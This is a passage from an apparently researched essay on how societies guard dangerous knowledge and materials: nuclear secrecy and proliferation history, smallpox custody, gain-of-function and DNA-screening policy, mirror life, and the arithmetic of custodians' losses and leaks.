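After the war, American officials disagreed about whether to guard knowledge or material. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a committee wrote for the State Department in 1946, recommended guarding material. An international organisation would control the world's uranium and thorium and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The committee accepted that the knowledge would become widespread, so secrecy about it would no longer be necessary. Wellerstein points out that thousands of tons of ore and the plants that process it are hard to pass on or hide, unlike facts and plans.

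Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added conditions that the Soviet Union found unacceptable. One was that no great power could use its veto to protect a country that broke the rules. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on all atomic weapons instead, the United States refused, and the talks ended without an agreement.

Researchers disagree about whether a better plan could have succeeded. According to Hatz's review, Zaidi and Dafoe blame the failure on growing hostility between the powers, fears for national sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. That suspicion was understandable, since the United States would have kept its bombs until the new controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have given up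 the chance to build any. But Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues report the view that Stalin was very unlikely to accept any form of international control, and that his bomb designers were loyal and determined not to lose the race.

### Secret from birth

Congress chose secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the category of Restricted Data and made it a crime, punishable by life imprisonment or death, to pass on such data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Earlier government secrets had been temporary, but Restricted Data had no end date and in principle included ideas that a private citizen or a foreigner had thought of alone. Wellerstein believes that about three people drafted and proofread the clause.

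The new Atomic Energy Commission soon found the category hard to administer. Physicists with no connection to the weapons programme began publishing popular articles with titles such as "How to Make an Atom Bomb". The commission's standard answer became "no comment", because censoring an article would confirm that it contained real secrets and approving it would seem to vouch for its contents.

Nuclear power made it harder to draw a boundary between civilian and military technology. Gas centrifuges, which separate the useful form of uranium from the rest, can produce fuel for power stations or for bombs. The United States wanted friendly countries to buy nuclear technology but also wanted to control how they used it. In 1968 Tony Benn, the British technology minister, complained in his diary that Britain was "tied hand and foot" and could not pass its nuclear technology to anyone without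 American permission.

### What the Soviet Union stole

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. Many American scientists had expected other countries to catch up in as little as five years. Espionage helped. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of reading notes on a history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of reports, most of them American, in the secret police's safes after the war. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Fuchs gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description in June 1945 of the bomb the Americans tested the following month.

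Secrecy failed to contain the design, but it is much less clear how much the stolen papers helped. The Soviets took slightly longer to copy the bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, quotes Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, as saying that his scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Officials had asked him why he needed as many as 70 people, and he ended up needing many times that number. Even the glues, washers and solder were different from the American ones, so the team had to measure their properties. Wellerstein thinks Soviet scientists used the papers as a goal and to check their own results.

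When Fuchs was arrested in 1950, many Americans concluded instead that ideas must be what mattered, because spies had stolen them. The government tightened secrecy, and political vetting then made it harder to recruit scientists for the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion.

Some leaks involved no spies. In November 1949 a senator demanding tighter secrecy revealed on live television that American scientists were working on a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. In 1953 the physicist John Wheeler took secret extracts about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train to Washington and lost them. Searchers took the sleeping car apart but never found the papers.

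### Working it out from open sources

From 1964 to 1967, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested whether outsiders could design a nuclear bomb without help from an insider like Fuchs. It called the test the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country might be next to build a bomb. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory chose three young physicists who knew nothing about the inner workings of nuclear weapons, allowed them only unclassified information, and asked for a credible design that would give a small nation significant influence abroad.

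In Livermore's Nth Country Experiment, physicists produced a nuclear weapon design that the laboratory's experts judged credible. This is strong evidence that secrecy no longer kept the basic design from competent physicists. But the team never had to obtain the material, make the parts or build the weapon, so the experiment didn't show how long a small country would have needed for those steps. The released papers are heavily redacted, so outsiders can't easily assess the design.

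The hydrogen bomb was a harder test because officials regarded its central idea as the ultimate secret. Wellerstein notes that somebody could have given it away on the back of a napkin. In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, tried to explain the idea in an article for the radical magazine *The Progressive*. He had interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the design. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) recounts his methods.

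The Department of Energy sued to stop the magazine from publishing Morland's article. It won a temporary order but later dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article that year. By then the lawsuit had drawn much more attention to Morland's guesses and in effect confirmed some of them. It had also made collecting hydrogen bomb information a cause for civil libertarians. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials there had declassified it by mistake.

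Morland had not shown that the idea was enough to build a weapon. A country can't use a hydrogen bomb design until it has a working atomic bomb, which takes a large industrial effort to build. Still, the government had gone to court to protect an idea that a determined amateur could put together from interviews and reference books.

### Why so few countries have the bomb

Mark and Scher count nine nuclear states and know of no widely publicised report that a non-state group has a nuclear weapon. They see this as a possible indirect success for Restricted Data law, which some people now cite as a precedent for classifying artificial intelligence research. But the small number has at least three other explanations. Bomb material is hard to make and its supply can be policed, treaties and alliances have given many countries reasons not to try, and designing a working weapon may take considerable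 tacit knowledge.

All four explanations predict that few countries will have the bomb, so the total of nine is not evidence for any one of them over the others. The history of the individual programmes is more useful. The table uses MacKenzie's accounts of countries that had some help from an earlier programme. For comparison, the Manhattan Project took about three years.

| Programme | Help from an earlier programme | Time taken |
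|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | A detailed design, from Fuchs | About 4 years (1945–1949) |
| Britain | More than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory | About 5 years (1947–1952) |
| France | Some scientists who had worked on bomb materials, but not on design | About 6 years (1954–1960) |
| China | Soviet training, a reactor and plans for a uranium plant, but little about weapon design | About 9 years (1955–1964) |
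| Pakistan | Reportedly, a complete Chinese design that had already passed a test | Several years to master the design |

None of the countries that had written secrets finished building nuclear weapons much faster than the people who started with none, which suggests that written secrets were not the main obstacle. The British planned in 1944 for an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 they had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. China had less to copy, and its scientists remembered the visiting Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak".

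These cases count against secrecy as the main explanation, but they do not show that tacit knowledge was the obstacle. Each country had to make its own plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a weapon. MacKenzie accepts that nobody can tell how long the design would have taken if the material had been available from the start. The countries also differed in wealth and urgency, and political opposition delayed the French.

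Livermore is the exception, because it could draw on the American stock of bomb material when it opened in 1952. Its designers also had all of Los Alamos's explicit knowledge, yet their first two tests failed, one so badly that the test tower was left standing. This is the cleanest evidence that tacit knowledge matters, although Dennis points out that Livermore chose to try unfamiliar designs and materials. A team that copied existing designs might have done better.

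MacKenzie and Spinardi also supported their thesis with interviews. American designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but told the two researchers that these programs left out important physics. The designers considered a prediction pretty good if the measured power of an explosion came within 25 per cent of it. They relied on judgement acquired from older colleagues and from tests to decide what to trust. Dennis reports that it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 people with that level of skill.

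The designers had a reason to stress judgement, since it was an argument against a treaty banning nuclear tests. But the minority of designers who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered. It may matter less for a simple weapon than for the advanced ones most of the designers had worked on. It also seems to matter less for hydrogen bombs, since three of the four other countries known to have moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the United States.

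Tacit knowledge can also stop being tacit. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on a technician with "golden hands", but now laboratories buy a machine. Much of the equipment for making weapons can now be bought too, though Iraq bought a great deal of it and still had not solved its problems when it was defeated in 1991. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, costlier and more likely to fail early on, but probably doesn't stop it. Mackenzie and Spinardi themselves could not rule out that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

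### Countries that could have built one

Some countries capable of building a bomb never did, and their restraint is much easier to explain by alliances, treaties and a lack of motive than by missing knowledge. West Germany and the Netherlands worked with Britain on centrifuges that could enrich uranium for bombs, but neither country built a bomb. By 1980, 22 countries had nuclear power stations. A power station alone does not give a country a bomb, but many of these countries had the scientists and the industry for a serious attempt.

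South Africa is an even clearer case because it built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. Shariati (2008), in *Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"*, used it to answer an argument in Physics Today for controlling how knowledge spreads through foreign training. He separated the probabilities that a country has the knowledge and technology by a given date (K), that it has the weapons (H), and that it uses them (U). K tends to rise as science advances, regardless of what anyone does. H and U depend more on regional tensions, so he thought governments should work on those.

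Shariati defined H as the chance of having weapons before a certain date, which can never fall as the date moves later. His argument works with a small correction, which is to define H as the chance of having them on the date itself. Under that definition, South Africa's H fell to nearly zero while its scientists still had the knowledge.

He went too far in claiming that every sufficiently motivated country had succeeded, since Iraq was strongly motivated and had not. Motive seems to determine which countries try, while material and skill affect how long they take and whether they finish before somebody stops them. Treaties reduce the reasons to build a weapon and make the material harder to get. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries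 from getting nuclear weapons.

Wellerstein thought there was still a sensible argument for secrecy, though it was hard to support with evidence. As he told D'Agostino, missing information might add time or expense to a weapons programme, which would give diplomats longer to work. His own view, as Shapin quotes it, is that without all the secrecy "the world would not measurably become more dangerous". He would not apply this to every technology, because the code of a computer virus is itself the finished weapon, whereas a bomb design is only the start of a long industrial project.

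### The costs of keeping everything

A small delay might be worthwhile if it cost little. American classification cost almost $17 billion in 2016, and the Los Angeles Review of Books puts the yearly cost at roughly $20 billion. These figures cover all official secrets, not only nuclear ones. In 2015 officials made 53,425 new decisions to classify information and marked a further 52.8 million documents as classified because they repeated material that was already secret.

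An official who considers releasing one fact sees a modest benefit, perhaps to solid-state physics, and a remote chance of helping a terrorist or a hostile state. A release cannot be undone, but a secret can still be released later, so the official waits. Each decision is reasonable, but over decades these decisions produce an enormous collection of mostly unimportant secrets. Wellerstein once received two copies of the same classification guide in which different reviewers had blacked out different passages. By combining the copies, he could sometimes read the full text, and the hidden passages were usually boring.

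The volume of secrets also discourages debate about matters that are no longer secret. Wellerstein found that even scholars avoided discussing a president's authority to use nuclear weapons because they assumed too much about it was classified, although plenty of information was public. He thinks this habit helped the American stockpile grow to an absurd size, while very few people made decisions that affected hundreds of millions. The political scientist Robert Dahl warned in 1953 that secrecy leads to rule by an elite.

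Custodians can also use secrecy to protect themselves. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to study how the body retained it, in most cases without their informed consent. In a 1947 memorandum, the Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff to keep secret any documents about human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. That information would not have helped anyone build a bomb, and the patients and their families had the strongest claim to it.

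## How are dangerous pathogens and methods guarded?

The usual way to guard the most dangerous pathogens is to keep them in as few places as possible. Inspectors can't protect a pathogen by tracking its quantity, because a thief can grow as much as he likes from one vial of live virus. Nuclear weapons are harder to copy, since a government that steals a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium.

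Governments guard smallpox more strictly than any other pathogen. The disease killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*. Vaccination ended its natural spread in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980. Only two laboratories may now hold live variola, the virus that causes smallpox. One belongs to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the other is VECTOR, a Russian state research centre at Koltsovo in Siberia. Both keep their samples frozen, but the virus would be infectious if thawed correctly.

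### Inspectors who can only ask

A committee that WHO set up in 1999 is the closest equivalent to a board of custodians for smallpox. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, its members come from every WHO region and oversee all research with live variola, the inspection of both repositories, and the supply of variola DNA to other researchers. They report each year to the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote. They do not hold the virus or choose the staff who do.

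In 2007 the Assembly asked for each laboratory to be inspected every two years. Independent experts carry out the inspections, usually after the annual shutdown and decontamination, when they can enter rooms that are hard to reach while staff are handling live virus. WHO publishes their reports after removing sensitive details. After a visit to Atlanta in 2017, WHO asked CDC for an improvement plan within 30 days but stated that CDC remained responsible for safe storage.

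Inspections have fallen behind schedule. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists 15 visits from 2009 to 2026. Of the 13 gaps between visits to the same laboratory, five lasted nearly three years or longer. The longest was at VECTOR, from February 2019 to October 2023, and the Covid-19 pandemic probably explains much of it.

The United States left WHO on 22 January (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026), but a WHO team still inspected CDC three months later. The team spent a week there and found nothing that needed immediate correction, according to WHO's overview (2026). However, a government that has left WHO has no vote in the Assembly, and may not feel bound if the Assembly one day votes to destroy the virus.

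### Three decades of postponement

WHO first planned to destroy the remaining smallpox virus in 1993. The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox* attributes the delay to pressure from the United States and other developed countries, which wanted to keep studying the virus in case the disease returned. The World Health Assembly has since repeatedly postponed the decision. Dawn reported on one "stormy discussion" in which Russia and the United States wanted to keep their samples and other countries wanted them destroyed.

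The case for destroying the smallpox virus is that an accident or theft at either laboratory could restart the disease in a world that stopped routine vaccination decades ago. Some governments also did not trust the owners with the virus. Global Health Watch's *Smallpox eradication* describes their alarm in 2005 at American plans to genetically modify it.

Those who want to keep the smallpox virus argue that researchers need it to test drugs, vaccines and diagnostic kits. By 2019 the World Health Organization's advisory committee was divided over whether the kits still required live virus, but it thought new antiviral drugs did. It has since advised by consensus that the laboratories should keep their stocks, partly because the research also helps against mpox, a related disease. The World Health Assembly agreed in 2024 and plans another review in 2029 or sooner.

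A committee that exists to oversee research on a virus is perhaps unlikely to conclude that the research should end, so an outside check would help. The American National Academies studied the uses of live variola in 2023 and 2024, but their study did not address whether to keep or destroy the virus, according to their *Public Release Briefing Slides Future State of Smallpox*.

### Birmingham and Bethesda

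In 1978 many more laboratories had the smallpox virus than today. Janet Parker, a medical photographer, worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England. She caught the disease that summer and became the last person known to have died of it. Her mother also caught it but recovered. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through a duct, but a court was not persuaded, and nobody has established the route for certain.

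The deaths of Parker and the laboratory's head, who killed himself during the outbreak, strengthened WHO's campaign to persuade laboratories to give up their smallpox stocks. By 1984 only one laboratory in Atlanta and one in Moscow officially had any, and Russia moved the Moscow collection to Koltsovo in 1994.

The word "officially" matters because WHO relied on governments to know what they had. On 1 July 2014, government employees were preparing to move a Food and Drug Administration laboratory from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus in Bethesda, Maryland. They found vials labelled "variola" in a storage room, as reported in Worthy News' *Vials of smallpox virus found where they shouldn’t have been*. The six vials dated from the 1950s. CDC found live virus in two and destroyed all six the following year.

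WHO's inspectors could not have found the vials, because they visited Atlanta and the vials were in Bethesda. The custodians had lost track of the vials, but nobody had stolen them, probably because nobody remembered that they existed.

VECTOR belonged to the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who left for the United States in 1992, wrote that the Soviet military had stored tonnes of smallpox for use in weapons. His figures are hard to verify, but if he was broadly right, the government most prepared to use smallpox as a weapon was one of the two that the world trusted to keep it.

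### What horsepox changed

In 2017 a Canadian team revealed that it had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA. The work cost about $100,000, according to a WIRED story transcribed by Podchaser, and it raised the possibility that somebody could rebuild smallpox the same way. The team published its paper in January 2018. An American drug company had funded the research, hoping to make a better vaccine. Because the team did not need the rest of the field to agree, Lewis discussed the work as a possible case of the unilateralist's curse.

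WHO had already asked a group of experts about this problem. PHM's *Smallpox eradication* records that the group met in June 2015 and that the Assembly considered its findings the next year. The group concluded that synthetic biology had made the return of smallpox more likely and that the risk could never again be zero. The virus's genetic sequence has been public since the 1990s, so destroying both collections would no longer remove the last copy.

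The ability to synthesize variola weakens the case for destroying the remaining samples less than it may appear to. Destroying them would still rule out a leak or theft from Atlanta or Koltsovo, neither of which requires the skill to build a virus. It would also be less final, because a well-equipped laboratory could probably make live variola again if scientists needed it for a good reason.

The ability to rebuild viruses has benefits too. WHO's committee noted in 2021 that one country had reconstructed the Covid-19 virus from its published sequence before reporting its first case (WHO). This helped it prepare tests early. A sequence also does not turn into a virus by itself. Researchers recently recovered smallpox DNA from two people buried in Chile, but recreating the virus would take deliberate laboratory work, according to Gavi's *Can an ancient virus be brought back to life?* (2026).

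### Asilomar

Biologists have also tried to limit their own research without treaties or inspections. In 1974, American molecular biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that a bacterium carrying a harmful gene might escape and spread. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied with the request.

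In February 1975, about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. They agreed to resume most of the research under precautions matched to the estimated danger, and to postpone the most worrying experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976. This gave it some force, because a laboratory that ignored the guidelines could lose its grants. NIH later relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

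Those guidelines have been amended many times, and in August 2026 NIH proposed replacing them. The replacement would cover all biohazards and reduce the paperwork for low-risk research. The public has until 19 October to respond to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026).

Asilomar worked under favourable conditions. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public money, and a delay of some months did little harm. The organisers also left deliberate weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda, which made agreement much easier. Most importantly, the scientists stopped before they had results, so they had no findings to keep secret.

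### The bird flu papers

Two influenza teams had already finished their experiments when anyone tried to restrain them in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Both teams wanted to learn whether it could start a pandemic and which mutations to watch for.

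The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, examined the two manuscripts before publication. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. Officials would give the full papers to scientists and health authorities who needed them. The next month, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted about a year.

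In March 2012 the board reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to let Kawaoka publish in full, and by 12 to 6 to let Fouchier do the same. The members had seen revised manuscripts, which made clear, among other things, that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. They had also heard more about how the findings could help public health, and the government had just introduced a new policy for supervising such research. Both papers appeared within about three months.

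The board's first plan had also proved unworkable, because it depended on a group of vetted readers and nobody could say who should be in it. The people with the best claim to the details were those watching for dangerous mutations in countries such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Egypt, where the virus was infecting people. There could have been hundreds of these readers, under many governments, and any one of them could have passed the papers on.

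American law made restricted sharing harder, because officials had few options between classifying research and leaving it open. Freedom of information requests might have forced the government to release a paper it held, while export controls might have kept the paper from foreign health workers. Participants at a WHO meeting in Geneva that February found no practical way to set up restricted sharing in time and preferred to delay full publication. Reviewers had already read the papers, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta.

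The Dutch government exerted control by insisting that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one.

The people who read a secret bomb design are government employees who accepted restrictions when they took the job. The flu scientists had accepted no such restrictions. To restrict access to their findings, they would have needed rules, a list of members and a way to punish leaks within a few weeks of the findings becoming news. A system set up before the research started might have worked better, though it would still have needed to settle who belonged on the list.

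### Refusing to pay for the experiment

American policy has since moved towards stopping risky experiments before they begin. In 2014 the government paused funding for some work that makes pathogens more dangerous or easier to spread, usually called gain-of-function research. It resumed the funding in 2017 with extra reviews. An executive order in May 2025 suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the notices the agency sent to researchers in the meantime.

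The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) took 14 months to produce. It bars federal agencies from funding work that is likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, making it resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Officials count an information hazard among the possible consequences. A single independent board must first review any work that might fall under the ban.

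Oversight depends heavily on researchers judging their own proposals. Each lead scientist must state in writing whether the work could qualify, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that it could not. If a project unexpectedly begins to qualify, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

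The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such research, welcomed the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he interprets it as forbidding experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, as well as any revival of the 1918 influenza virus. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories are so broad that they will make it harder to prepare for outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes an officer of the society who would rather pay for safer laboratories and better training.

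The society has a point about breadth. The antibiotic-resistance experiment that Bostrom described would produce one of the seven outcomes, so its funding could depend on what a reviewer thinks "significant" means. But a narrow list of named pathogens would miss anything new, which is why officials moved away from lists.

Refusing to fund dangerous research has an advantage over censoring papers, because nobody can leak a result that does not exist. But it only restricts people who want the money. The ban would not have stopped the horsepox experiment, which a private company funded in Canada. Officials say they will look at privately funded research later. They have also exempted most work done only on a computer, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. The exemption covers designing new biological agents, but the ban applies once somebody proposes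 to make one.

### Checking DNA orders

Most people who want to make a virus from its sequence would have to buy DNA, so the companies that sell it can stop them. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* recounts how a *Guardian* reporter ordered part of the smallpox genome through the post in 2006, which showed how little the companies were checking.

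Many DNA suppliers now compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for before deciding whether to make it. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, presented an early argument for leaving this screening to the industry, which was that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to update as technology advances.

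Experience has made voluntary screening look weaker. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack argues that a supplier who skips the checks may win the order. His own company already screens, so a legal requirement would burden less careful competitors more, but that does not make him wrong. If a buyer tries 20 suppliers and each has a 99 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one accepts is about 18 per cent.

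In June 2026 the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined scientists in asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports their concern that AI will weaken the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January would require suppliers to check orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

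It is hard to tell which federal rules on screening synthetic DNA orders now apply. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, a framework written under President Biden set six requirements from April 2025 for companies supplying federally funded researchers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says the Trump administration dropped it later that year and promised something stronger. Yet Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, treats a federal standard as still in force and due to become stricter on 13 October 2026. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* lists a *Science* report on new American rules for ordering synthetic DNA, which won "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts.

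The stricter standard would have suppliers look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a list. Software can now produce such sequences by redesigning a protein to look unfamiliar while keeping its function. Function is much harder to check than resemblance to a list, and as of 2 October the US government had not issued the guidance it had promised. An American rule would also cover only part of the market. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's suppliers at about 34 per cent.

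### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to make mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of them reversed.

Katarzyna Adamala and colleagues warned in *Science* that immune systems might not detect a mirror bacterium, because they recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. Viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. It could then infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment with little to stop it. Several of the scientists had been interested in making mirror cells before they studied the risks.

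A group of scientists thought nobody could build a mirror bacterium for at least a decade. They asked laboratories not to try to build one, and funders not to pay for such work, unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe. The 2026 American ban covers mirror organisms, but only in a footnote.

This may be the easiest kind of hazard to guard. There is no sample to steal, no one has built a career or a business on the finished organism, and creating the organism would take a long effort by specialists who mostly know one another. The group could therefore be open, and it published a technical report of about 300 pages along with its warning. That openness does create an attention hazard, because it draws notice to the danger.

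Deciding where to stop the research will be the hard part. Individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and they may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. But as chemists learn to make larger ones, they will also be developing the parts for a mirror cell. Researchers lose nothing by holding back today, but restraint may become harder when building a mirror cell is only a small step beyond profitable work.

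### Instructions or skill?

The history of biological weapons gives some reason to doubt an assumption behind all these measures, that a person who obtained the sample, paper or DNA could use it.

The Soviet bioweapons programme was well funded and employed tens of thousands of people, but it struggled. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by the biosecurity researcher Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, uses interviews with former weapons scientists to explain why. When the Soviets prepared to produce an anthrax weapon at a new plant in Kazakhstan, the staff had the written procedures of the laboratory that developed it, but they still needed several years and the help of people who had worked on the weapon elsewhere. Secrecy slowed the programme further by keeping scientists from learning how colleagues at other sites had solved the same problems.

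Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had money, land and university graduates. In the early 1990s it tried to make biological weapons and failed every time. Its members once sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a Tokyo building, using what turned out to be a harmless vaccine strain. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. The sect had more success with chemical weapons, and in 1995 it killed 13 people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study and concluded that the need for hands-on skill had been a serious obstacle.

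Both cases are old, and the failures had other causes too, including bad management and, in Aum's case, the wrong bacteria. They are also weak evidence about people who already have the skill. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, and the FBI concluded that the sender was one of the custodians, Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

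Language models might narrow the gap between reading instructions and following them, because a novice can ask one what went wrong. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with language models or to use only the internet. The participants tried harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of rebuilding a virus. In the group with models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group.

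Those percentages represent four and five people. With so few successes, a rough 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have cut the success rate by four-fifths or nearly tripled it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the separate tasks, success was about 1.4 times as likely with a model, but the interval still included no effect. The trial is good evidence that models did not turn most novices into competent virologists in the summer of 2025. It cannot rule out a modest benefit, and even a slight increase in a low success rate matters when the harm could be very large.

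Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. This suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding the novices back. Tacit knowledge takes time at the bench to acquire, but better models can fix the problem of bad advice fairly quickly. The models in the trial were more than a year old by the autumn of 2026, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with newer ones.

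## Can a body of custodians outlast its founders?

No organisation has guarded a nuclear secret for even a century, so nobody can yet measure how long such custody lasts, but we can still calculate how reliable the custodians would have to be. They can fail through loss, when nobody competent remains to carry on the work, or through a leak, when an outsider learns what they were withholding. The success and leak rates in the first two calculations below are illustrative.

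### The arithmetic of loss

Sebeok's relay system, with a renewal every 250 years, needs 40 handovers in 10,000 years. If each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all succeed is p^40.

| Chance that each handover succeeds | Chance that all 40 succeed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 13% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.7% | 89% |
| 99.9% | 96% |

For a 90 per cent chance of getting through the whole period, each handover can have no more than about a 1 in 380 chance of failing. If custodians serve for 25 years each, every 250-year interval also contains ten changes of staff, and each change must succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time to give a 99 per cent chance of getting through the interval.

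This calculation treats the first failure as final, which is too pessimistic if a later generation can start again, as the builders at Ise did. Suppose that 5 per cent of handovers fail, but that a lapsed body has an even chance of restarting at each later renewal date. Over the long run it would be working about 91 per cent of the time, although its chance of an unbroken record over 40 handovers would be only 13 per cent. Such lapses may be acceptable at a sealed repository, but not at a store where people have to replace leaking containers.

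### The arithmetic of leaks

Let n be the number of people who hold a secret and r the chance that any one of them leaks it in a given year. If r is small and stays constant, and the members act independently, the chance of at least one leak in t years is:

1 − e^(−rnt)

If each member leaks on average once in 10,000 years of service (r = 0.0001), a body of ten has about a 10 per cent chance of a leak in a century, and a body of fifty has a 39 per cent chance. Over 10,000 years, even the body of ten would almost certainly leak. To keep its risk over that period to 5 per cent, each member's rate would have to fall to about one in two million a year.

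Custodians can recover lost knowledge, but they cannot undo a leak. Appointing successors maintains the risk of a leak, because as many people know the secret in the body's third century as in its first.

### Estimating the leak rate

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used nearly the same formula to argue that large conspiracies soon come to light. He estimated r from three American secrets that did:

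- PRISM, a surveillance programme at the National Security Agency, which had 30,000 staff. It stayed secret for about six years.
- The Tuskegee experiment, in which government doctors withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis. He counted 6,700 people and 25 years.
- Misleading forensic evidence at the FBI, where he counted 500 people and six years.

Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time each secret came out. The first two cases gave a rate of about 4 in a million per person per year, and the FBI case gave 245 in a million. The illustrative rate of 0.0001, or 100 in a million, lies between them.

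The rate greatly affects how large a group of custodians can be. Grimes calculated that, at the lowest rate, a group of up to 125 members could keep the risk of a leak below 5 per cent for a century. At the FBI's rate, the same formula gives a maximum of two members.

In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen argues that Grimes's figures cannot support general conclusions. He points out that Grimes could sample only secrets that came out, which may make r too high. Drawing on the philosopher M Dentith, he also objects that Grimes counted whole workforces when far fewer people may have known, which would make r too low. If only 300 of the National Security Agency's staff had known about PRISM, the estimate of r would rise a hundredfold.

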